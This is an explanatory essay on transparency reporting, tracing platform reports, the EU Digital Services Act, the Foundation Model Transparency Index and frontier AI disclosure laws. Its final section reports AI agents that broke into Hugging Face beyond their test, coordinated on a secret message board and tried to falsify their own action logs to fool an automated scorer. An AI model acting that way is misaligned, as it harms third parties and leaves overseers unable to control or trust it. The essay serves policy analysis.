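# Tech-industry transparency reports as a template for AI safety disclosure

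## What a transparency report is and how it became a legal duty for platforms

A transparency report is a document in which a company regularly publishes a set list of facts about conduct that outsiders cannot see. Technology companies began publishing these reports in 2010, at first to show how often governments asked them for users' data or told them to take material down. Many later added figures on their own content moderation, meaning the removal, restriction or labelling of users' posts and accounts. The European Union made these reports a legal duty for online services. In 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that AI developers publish them too.

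Google published the first transparency report on 20 April 2010 and called it the Government Requests tool. It was a map showing how many requests for user data and how many requests to remove content each country's government agencies had sent to Google and YouTube from July to December 2009. In *Greater transparency around government* (2010), David Drummond, then Google's chief legal officer, argued that censorship of the web was growing, that the public had little data about it, and that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". He promised new figures every six months. Google introduced the name "Transparency Report" with the second release, in September 2010.

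Google explained in its notes to the tool, *Government requests directed to Google and YouTube* (2010), that its count included court orders to remove content, even when they arose from private disputes, but excluded all requests that private parties sent it directly. For China, Google showed a question mark instead of a removal figure, because Chinese officials treat censorship demands as state secrets. For user data, Google gave the number of requests but not how often it had handed data over. It wrote that the requests took so many legal forms that it had not yet found a meaningful way to add up the outcomes.

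Brazil led both lists, with 3,663 requests for user data, or about 20 a day, and 291 requests to remove content, according to MercoPress's *Brazil, US top list of nations demanding private information on Google users* (2010). Google complied fully or partly with 82.5% of the removal requests. It attributed the high numbers partly to the popularity in Brazil of orkut, a social network it then owned. Most of the removal requests about orkut concerned alleged impersonation or defamation, so the totals are not good evidence that Brazil's government was the most censorious in the world.

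The line did not show how much content the 291 requests covered, and a single request can name one web page or thousands. Google began counting the items named in requests only with the period that ended in June 2010, according to *Government requests to remove content*, the page where it now publishes this data. For that period, Netimperative's *Google censorship tools reveals Govt. attempts to block data* (2010) gives the number of requests, and Bommasani and colleagues give the number of items. CTV News' *Brazil gov't leads all in Google content removal requests* gives both numbers for the following half-year.

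| Period | Removal requests from Brazil | Items named | Share of requests Google complied with, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2009 | 291 | not counted | 82.5% |
| January–June 2010 | 398 | over 19,000 | 67.6% |
| July–December 2010 | 263 | over 12,300 | 76% |

In the first half of 2010, the average Brazilian request named about 48 items. The last column is a share of requests, so refusing to remove one blog post counts as much as refusing to remove ten thousand links. Google switched to a share of items in 2019, so the older and newer percentages are not comparable. Even specialists misread these columns. Bommasani and colleagues write that Google complied with 68 of Brazil's 398 requests, but the published figure was 67.6 per cent.

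The totals also don't measure how serious a request was. *Going Offline*, by Orcutt and McCall, gives two examples from the data for late 2010. British officials complained about 93,000 online advertisements that led to the page of a fake government agency, and Thai leaders complained about 43 YouTube videos that mocked or criticised their king. The British complaint covered about two thousand times as many items, but most people worried about censorship would care more about the Thai one.

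### What counts as a transparency report

Bommasani and colleagues define a transparency report as a recurring public report of key metrics on legal requests and on the enforcement of a platform's policies. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that has catalogued these reports since 2014, also counts single releases in its *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025). To qualify, a report must contain statistics, not just a narrative about the company's values. The statistics can cover either how the company answers requests from governments and other third parties or how it enforces its own rules against accounts and content.

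The requirement that the report recur is worth keeping, since one release cannot show a change. Under this stricter definition, a transparency report is a public report that a company writes about its own conduct and issues at fixed intervals, covering the same facts each time.

Transparency reports are easy to confuse with several other kinds of disclosure. Suppose a platform reports that 5% of the posts its automated filter removed in the last six months were removed in error. If the platform publishes only a transparency report, it chooses how to calculate that figure and nobody else sees the records. In an independent audit, an outside body would check the figure against the platform's records. Researchers with access to the platform's data could study their own questions, such as whether the errors mostly affected speakers of one language. An incident report would cover a single event,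 such as a weekend when the filter deleted thousands of news articles, and its timing would depend on the event rather than on a regular schedule.

### The four usual parts

According to Bommasani and colleagues, social media companies typically divide their reports into four parts, one of which covers requests for user data from police, courts and parties to lawsuits. In June 2011, *Updated and more detailed Transparency Report* (Braithwaite, 2011) announced that Google would publish the share of these requests it complied with, which its earlier reports had left out. Google could not share any national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records issued under a gag order, until December 2016. Google's *A new look for our Transparency Report* described that as the result of a years-long effort.

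Another part covers legal takedown requests, in which a government uses local law to have content removed. The usual figures are requests by country and the compliance rate, as in Brazil's line. Whether to comply is often a judgment call. In 2009 an Argentine federal prosecutor asked Google to take down material about himself and his wife, a judge, on two political blogs. Google removed part of one blog that revealed private information about the judge and refused the rest of the request.

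Transparency reports usually cover intellectual property in a separate section, because the requests come in bulk from private owners of copyrights and trademarks. In its first report, the *2014 Transparency Report*, the online marketplace Etsy said it had received 6,997 valid takedown notices and removed 176,137 listings by 42,526 sellers in response. Etsy did not decide whether the claims had merit, and it cautioned that not all of the listings infringed someone's rights.

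The remaining part covers enforcement of the company's own rules, and Etsy was the first platform to include it, in July 2015. During 2014, Etsy's software and users had raised 305,762 flags against listings and shops that seemed to break its policies, for example by selling factory-made goods as handmade. Staff reviewed 73% of the flags and software handled the rest. Etsy closed 168,288 accounts for breaches unrelated to intellectual property. It also received 41 official requests for members' private information that year and produced information in response to 32.

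That is about four thousand closed accounts for every official request, which suggests that Etsy's own decisions affect its sellers more than official requests do. The older parts of a transparency report cover pressure from outside the company. Google had good reason to count government requests fully, because any embarrassment would fall largely on governments. A company reporting on its own enforcement has a reason to leave out its mistakes. Etsy published the number of accounts it closed but not how many it closed in error. Its lawyers also added a note that the company had no obligation to publish another report or to update this one.

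### How the practice spread, and where it stalled

Bommasani and colleagues cite Access Now's counts of six companies with transparency reports in 2012, over 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. The early figures are uncertain. *Mixed traditions*, a study of telecommunications companies' reports, also cites Access Now but gives two companies in 2012 and 71 in 2020. Both series show the same steep rise in the mid-2010s.

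Most of the growth came after June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden revealed how the US National Security Agency collected data from technology and telephone companies. Companies suspected of giving governments everything had an obvious interest in publishing how much they gave. Apple published its first report on 16 June 2013, within days of the first Snowden stories, and Facebook's owner followed in August. The large American telephone companies, including Verizon and AT&T, published theirs in early 2014. Of the 85 companies in Access Now's index as of November 2024, 47 released their first report in 2014 or 2015.

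Civil society groups kept up the pressure on companies by ranking them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave companies stars for good practice. Its 2014 edition of *Who Has Your Back*, on copyright and trademark complaints, gave stars only for policies a company had made public. Etsy earned four stars out of five and explained in its first transparency report that it had missed the fifth because it had not yet published one. Ranking Digital Rights scored companies in its Corporate Accountability Index. High scorers such as Apple and WordPress advertised their results, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Twitter restructured its report following recommendations from New America, a think tank, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

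The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of advocacy organisations and academics proposed in May 2018, became the reference text for content moderation. *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) asked companies for numbers, notice and appeal. A company should publish how many posts and accounts were flagged by users or software and how many it removed or suspended, broken down by the rule broken, the format of the content, the source of the flag and the location of the people affected. It should publish these figures regularly, ideally every quarter, in a machine-readable format. Notice meant telling users which clause they had violated and how the company had detected the violation. Appeal meant review by a person who had no part in the original decision.

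Twelve platforms, including Facebook, Google, Apple and Twitter, endorsed the Santa Clara Principles. But New America's *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (2019) found that although all three platforms published reports on their own enforcement, the reports lacked many detailed breakdowns. The coalition behind the principles later conceded that very few companies had fully met its demands. The OECD's *Transparency reporting*, a wider survey, criticised platforms' reports for their limited informative value and comparability.

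Because the reports were voluntary, companies could also stop publishing them or take old ones down. Access Now complained in *Going dark* that the website host DreamHost and the publishing platform Medium had each released only one report in five years. Only one company in the November 2024 index, the VPN provider Private Internet Access, released its first report after 2021. The worst case was X, formerly Twitter, which had been among the earliest to report. When X published a new transparency report in September 2024, it took down all the reports from before its change of ownership, according to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025).

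### The Digital Services Act

Calls for a legal duty to publish transparency reports began when the practice did. When Google launched its tool in 2010, ACLU of Northern California's *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments* welcomed it and said such disclosure should be mandatory. In the United States, such a duty can conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The European Union created one with the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online services to report on content moderation and places heavier duties on the largest.

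The DSA removes the choice of whether to report. Since 17 February 2024 every provider of "intermediary services", the law's term for businesses that transmit or store other people's content, has had to publish a report at least once a year. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large online platform, which is one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. To make that threshold workable, online platforms above the small-firm size must publish their own estimate of their EU user numbers every six months. The duties build up by type of service, as European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* sets them out:

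| Provider | How often | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Yearly | Orders from authorities, moderation measures, amount of content taken down, accuracy and error rate of automated moderation |
| Hosting services | Yearly | Also notices from users and from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies whose notices get priority |
| Online platforms | Yearly | Also out-of-court disputes and suspensions of users for misuse |
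| Very large online platforms and search engines | Every six months | Also the qualifications and language skills of moderation staff |

The list of contents was meant to stop platforms from reporting only what flattered them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that voluntary reporting let platforms choose what to include, and so report on matters that suited them. Companies would rather not publish figures such as error rates and the number of moderators for each language. In the first round under the DSA, X disclosed over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish.

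The DSA also requires disclosure about individual decisions, which totals still reveal little about. Whenever a hosting service removes or restricts a user's content, it must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the grounds and cites the law or the clause of the terms of service. This makes the "notice" in the Santa Clara Principles a legal requirement. Online platforms must also submit each statement to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission has run since September 2023. Anyone can search and download the anonymised records. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, credits the arrangement with protecting users' speech and letting researchers measure how well moderation works. Voluntary reports had offered only aggregates, partly to protect users' privacy, so readers could not examine the individual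 decisions behind a total.

Another weakness of voluntary reports was that companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm the numbers, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Under the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must, at least once a year, assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and undergo an independent audit. Within three months of receiving the auditor's report, they must publish it with the risk assessment and a statement of how they will act on the auditor's recommendations. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public on the platform. To get internal data, they need a national regulator to grant them "vetted researcher" status, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against those risks.

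The reports were not comparable at first, because companies used different file formats and content categories, and the largest platforms reported on different six-month periods depending on when the Commission had designated them. To address this, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced compulsory templates, which applied from 1 July 2025. Very large platforms now all report on January to June and July to December, other providers report on the calendar year, and all must publish within two months of the period's end.

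The templates specify reporting choices that Google had to make for itself in 2010. For orders to remove illegal content, a platform fills in one row for each category of content and each member state, giving the number of orders, the number of items they named, and the median times it took to acknowledge an order and to carry it out. For notices from users, it must separate removals based on law from removals based on its own terms. Platforms can explain the figures in a space beside them. Reports must stay online for at least five years, and a company that corrects one must label the new version and leave the old one up. X deleted the more recent of Twitter's voluntary reports, which a rule like this would have prohibited if it had covered them.

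The duty is narrower than the voluntary practice in one respect. The rows for government orders cover only EU member states, so a platform can comply without publishing anything about requests from the US, Indian or Brazilian governments. Access Now leaves DSA reports out of its index partly because the law is about content, while voluntary reports can also cover threats to privacy. Reporting on government requests, Google's original subject, remains largely voluntary.

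The first reports using the common templates came out in February 2026, and the largest services published a second round in August. Smaller providers will publish their first full-year reports in the new format in early 2027. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), readers can now compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make about issues such as scams or the protection of minors. The templates also use the same categories as the Transparency Database, so anyone can check a platform's report against the statements of reasons it filed. A mismatch would show that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but a match is weaker evidence because the platform supplies both, and a decision it never recorded would be missing from each.

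## Transparency reports and scores for AI models

In February 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that each developer of a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, regularly publish a report with set contents. The aim was to adopt the social media platforms' practice without repeating their mistakes. Those companies had mostly started or expanded their reports after outsiders documented some harm. Bommasani and colleagues wanted AI companies to start reporting earlier, while the industry was young.

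### The 2024 proposal

The proposal rests on six principles. At their best, platform reports already met three of them. They were centralised, so readers knew where to look, and they had a predictable structure, usually the same four parts. Some companies also gave enough context to interpret a figure, for example by explaining whom they counted as a user. Platform reports generally lacked the other three: contents specified by someone other than the company, standardisation across companies, and a stated method for each statistic.

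Bommasani and colleagues took the report's contents from the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), an academic index launched in 2023 that scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. Each indicator is a yes-or-no disclosure criterion worth one point, such as whether the developer discloses how much energy it used to build the model. A developer that preferred not to answer would keep the entry in its report, since readers might otherwise not notice the gap, and would explain its choice where possible.

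A model's test score depends partly on how the test is run. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, with that of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scores weren't comparable, because Google had prompted Gemini to reason step by step, while the GPT-4 figure came from a plain prompt with five worked examples.

Figures on rule-breaking by users have a similar problem, because a developer can easily count the violations it detects but not the ones it misses. Social media companies address this by having people check a random sample of posts, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that AI developers sample the use of their models in the same way.

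They also checked how much of their list governments were already asking for, by comparing the 100 indicators with six policies.

| Policy | Kind, as of February 2024 | Matching indicators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, negotiated but not yet in force | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Bill | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | Voluntary | 9 |
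| White House commitments | Voluntary | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | Binding, but disclosure only to the government | 5 |

Fifty-seven of the indicators appeared in none of the six policies. General descriptions were among the most common requirements. Five policies required developers to describe a model's limitations, four its abilities and four its risks. No policy required developers to disclose anything about the pay or working conditions of the people who label and write training data.

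Of the six, only the EU AI Act is now binding. Its rules for foundation models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the transparency bill lapsed when that Congress ended the same month. Canada meant its code to apply until it passed a national AI law, but the bill for that law also lapsed in January 2025. The G7 code and the White House commitments were voluntary, and companies did not always show that they were keeping them. The White House commitments included protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a review which found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing on how they did this.

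### What AI companies publish now

The main safety disclosure from most leading developers is the system card, a document that describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Unlike a transparency report, a system card is published when a model is released rather than on a regular schedule, and the company decides what goes in it.

That discretion makes it easy for companies to leave out information they once disclosed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 said the company used human reviewers and automated classifiers to enforce its usage rules, and could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke them. In the system card for o3, a 2025 model, Wan and colleagues found far less on the subject, mainly that the model can refuse to generate an image when a request may violate OpenAI's policies. Readers of the newer card can't tell whether OpenAI still enforces its rules as strictly as before.

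Companies also disclose more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues examined in 2025, 12 published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Good capability scores help sell a model, while someone suing the company could use the risks it published.

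Some AI companies also publish periodic reports of the kind Google introduced. OpenAI has published half-yearly counts of government requests for user data, and Anthropic has published figures on such requests and on the accounts it bans. The FMTI includes an indicator for statistics on the enforcement of usage rules, which its designers modelled on social media reports. In 2025, Anthropic was the only company to earn every point in the group of five indicators that includes this one. None of the index's 100 indicators covers government requests for user data, the original subject of Google's reports, so publishing those figures does not raise a company's score.

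### How the index works

The FMTI divides its indicators into three domains. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the developer releases it. The remaining 36, the "downstream" indicators, cover how people use the model and what the developer does about misuse.

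How informative a point is depends on the wording of its indicator. In 2023 and 2024 a developer could earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues decided that this rewarded empty statements such as "text generation". Since 2025 the indicator has been harder to satisfy with marketing copy, because the developer has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage of training in which it shapes a model's behaviour.

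For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to each write a report addressing all 100 indicators for its flagship model. Seven agreed and had four weeks to do so, with extensions of up to two more. The team wrote the reports for six other companies that it considered too important to leave out. It used public documents for these, along with an AI agent that searched for anything the researchers had missed. Two researchers then scored every answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

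Companies could contest their scores before publication. They initially had a week to respond, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

Scores measure how much a company discloses, so a company with an unsafe model can still score high. A company earns the point for publishing risk evaluations regardless of the results. For example, IBM reported a result of 0.81 for one of its Granite models on a test for leaking personal information, where higher is better, but a result of 0.2 would have earned the same point. The researchers have no access to company records, so their scoring is no substitute for an independent audit.

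### The scores so far

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2023 the team relied on public information. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). These disclosures added 14.2 points to that year's average, though they varied in substance. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gave substantial information about the computing power and energy it had used for training. Several companies gained points on labour with the slight disclosure that they hired no outside data workers.

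Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the index. The score of the French developer Mistral fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. Among the companies scored for the first time in 2025, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba got 32 and 26, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

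Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Only IBM (about $10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) said what their models had cost to build. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, though such overlap can inflate scores. Google said it withheld its computing figures because they could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Anthropic's report used the same sentence as its explanation for 27 indicators, calling the information proprietary.

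No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index had appeared by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) republishes the 2025 edition as a journal article, without a new round of scoring.

### How much of the fall is real

The 17-point drop between 2024 and 2025 comes mostly from a change in which companies the team scored. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged about 22 in 2025. The average for the nine companies in the table fell six points, from about 55 to 49.

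Even the scores of those nine companies are not fully comparable between 2024 and 2025, because all nine wrote their own reports in 2024 but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. A company can include information in its own report that outsiders could never find. The average score for the seven that wrote reports in both years fell from 56 to 54.

The indicators had also changed. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter, like the one on capabilities. For example, an evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. A few became easier. A developer now has to name only its five largest sources of each type of data, and it can earn some points by saying that a supplier holds the information and naming that supplier. The test probably got harder overall, so a two-point fall is weak evidence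 that these seven companies as a group became more secretive.

The evidence against particular companies is stronger. Wan and colleagues compared answers on indicators that had not changed and found several cases where a company had stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had identified Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but no longer named one. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's case is less damning, because it lost the point for open weights when its new flagship was a closed model, which is a change in what it sells.

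Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% (7 of 23) in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). These percentages somewhat exaggerate the change, because the 2025 group included companies, such as Apple and Adobe, that the team had not approached the year before. But Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI each wrote a report in 2024 and none in 2025, which no change in the indicators can explain. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business with corporate customers.

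The best like-for-like comparison comes from outside the index team. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied one fixed set of 24 FMTI indicators to 41 releases from 17 families of models with public weights. All 24 indicators concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases within a family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. In total, developers stopped meeting an indicator 38 times and newly met one 28 times.

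That is a net loss of ten points over 24 comparisons, or less than half a point per release on a 24-point scale, which suggests a slow decline. The totals also don't reflect some of the information readers lost. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the share of each, and no later Llama report in the study does the same. Yet Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2, because Meta explained more about how it had processed the data.

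Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, so older models get credit for anything their developers published after release, which may make the decline look steeper than it was. The study also leaves out closed models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't show whether disclosure declined there too.

### Objections to the index

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, criticized the index in 2023 in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Its main complaint was that a company could climb the ranking without changing how it works, by hiring people to write something for each of the 100 indicators. Releasing the weights and the training data, which EleutherAI considers central to transparency in research, earned only three points. GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it was made.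 By EleutherAI's count, a model whose developers released the data, the weights and the evaluation procedures could score as low as 30.

EleutherAI also argued that the index favoured companies that sell access to a model over groups that give one away. Its example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from an international research collaboration, which lost points because its developers did not report how many people it affected. Nobody can know that about a model anyone can download and run privately. The index gave BLOOM-Z 53, and EleutherAI's own rescoring gave it 85. The critics had a stake, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

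In correspondence quoted in EleutherAI's critique, the index team said that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators, not just one. EleutherAI checked GPT-4's scores and found that OpenAI had earned five of the six without releasing any weights, so the reply does little to rebut the charge. The team also said that researchers who hold no user data could earn the related points by saying so. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim everything someone might later hold against them.

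Later editions addressed some of these complaints. In 2024, when developers could submit their own evidence, Hugging Face and its partners, the index's entrants for open research models, received the highest score, 85, for a different model, StarCoder. That result makes a strong bias against open models unlikely, although it also suggests that the 2023 search had missed or undervalued documents. EleutherAI had asked how much scores changed during negotiations with companies, and the team now publishes that. It had also objected that developers who rent computing power may not know how much energy they used. Those developers can now earn the point by naming the supplier that does know. Nathan Lambert, one of the critique's four authors, reviewed the 2025 indicators.

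The objection about paperwork still applies. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 edition that companies can game a transparency score and that they had made many points easy to earn. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of the gap reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that depend on things anyone can check, such as public weights or a change log, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. But that gap is much narrower than the overall one, so willingness to fill in the form probably explains much of the rest. Amazon's score of 39 comes from a report Amazon wrote, and DeepSeek's 32 comes from one the researchers wrote, so ranking them by score cannot show which company is more open.

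## Disclosure laws for frontier AI and the reporting of incidents

A company that ignores the Foundation Model Transparency Index only loses points, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is legally binding. Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that withholds certain safety information has risked a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

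SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

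### What developers must disclose in California

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

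Because the framework is binding, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without them. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. Companies write their own commitments, so they can word them loosely enough to win such disputes.

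SB 53 also requires a "transparency report", which is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, not at regular intervals. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough, so in practice SB 53 makes part of the system card compulsory. A developer can redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years.

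SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries are the law's closest equivalent to a periodic report, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are confidential too. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated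 summary each year.

### Why the definition of an incident matters

A company that publishes a report every six months has to publish one even when it has nothing to report, so readers see a zero. If a company only has to report incidents when they happen, readers can't tell why there is no report. The company may have had no incident, failed to notice one, decided that an event didn't meet the definition, or illegally withheld a report. The value of an incident-reporting law therefore depends heavily on which events trigger a report.

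SB 53 has four triggers, three of which require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring"

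The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The theft of a model's weights, however capable the model, doesn't trigger a report unless someone is hurt or catastrophic harm follows.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident but set shorter reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act has its own definition.

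| Law | Deadline for an incident report | Outside check | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None required | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit from 2028 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The Commission can evaluate models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

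New York also counts the reporting deadline differently. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The law also gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

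Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an auditor will check each year whether a large developer is complying with the law, under rules on competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required audits. A draft of California's SB 53 also included annual audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

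The EU AI Act requires providers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its definition of a serious incident is also wider than California's and includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

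### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that work through long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability but had not told them to attack a real company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model for internal use only was mainly responsible.

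The public learned about the incident in stages. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and the length of Hugging Face's report comes from Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own |
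| Late July | Hugging Face | A 23-page technical report with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on a secret message board, and the activity leading up to the breach began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report on the incident and its response |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups | A 91-page investigation of the agents' behaviour |

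None of this came from SB 53. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could have applied.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that trigger in July and found each part uncertain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might have just used every available means to finish their task. The exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the statute's wording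 supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exception. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove, since the incident had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

The case for a mandatory report became stronger after Snow spoke. METR and Redwood found that the agents had tried to falsify the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scorer. A lawyer could therefore still argue that the agents weren't deceiving OpenAI to escape its monitoring. On the question of risk, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models had become capable enough to make a real loss of control possible. The state's conclusion is still defensible, but much less obvious than it looked on 10 August.

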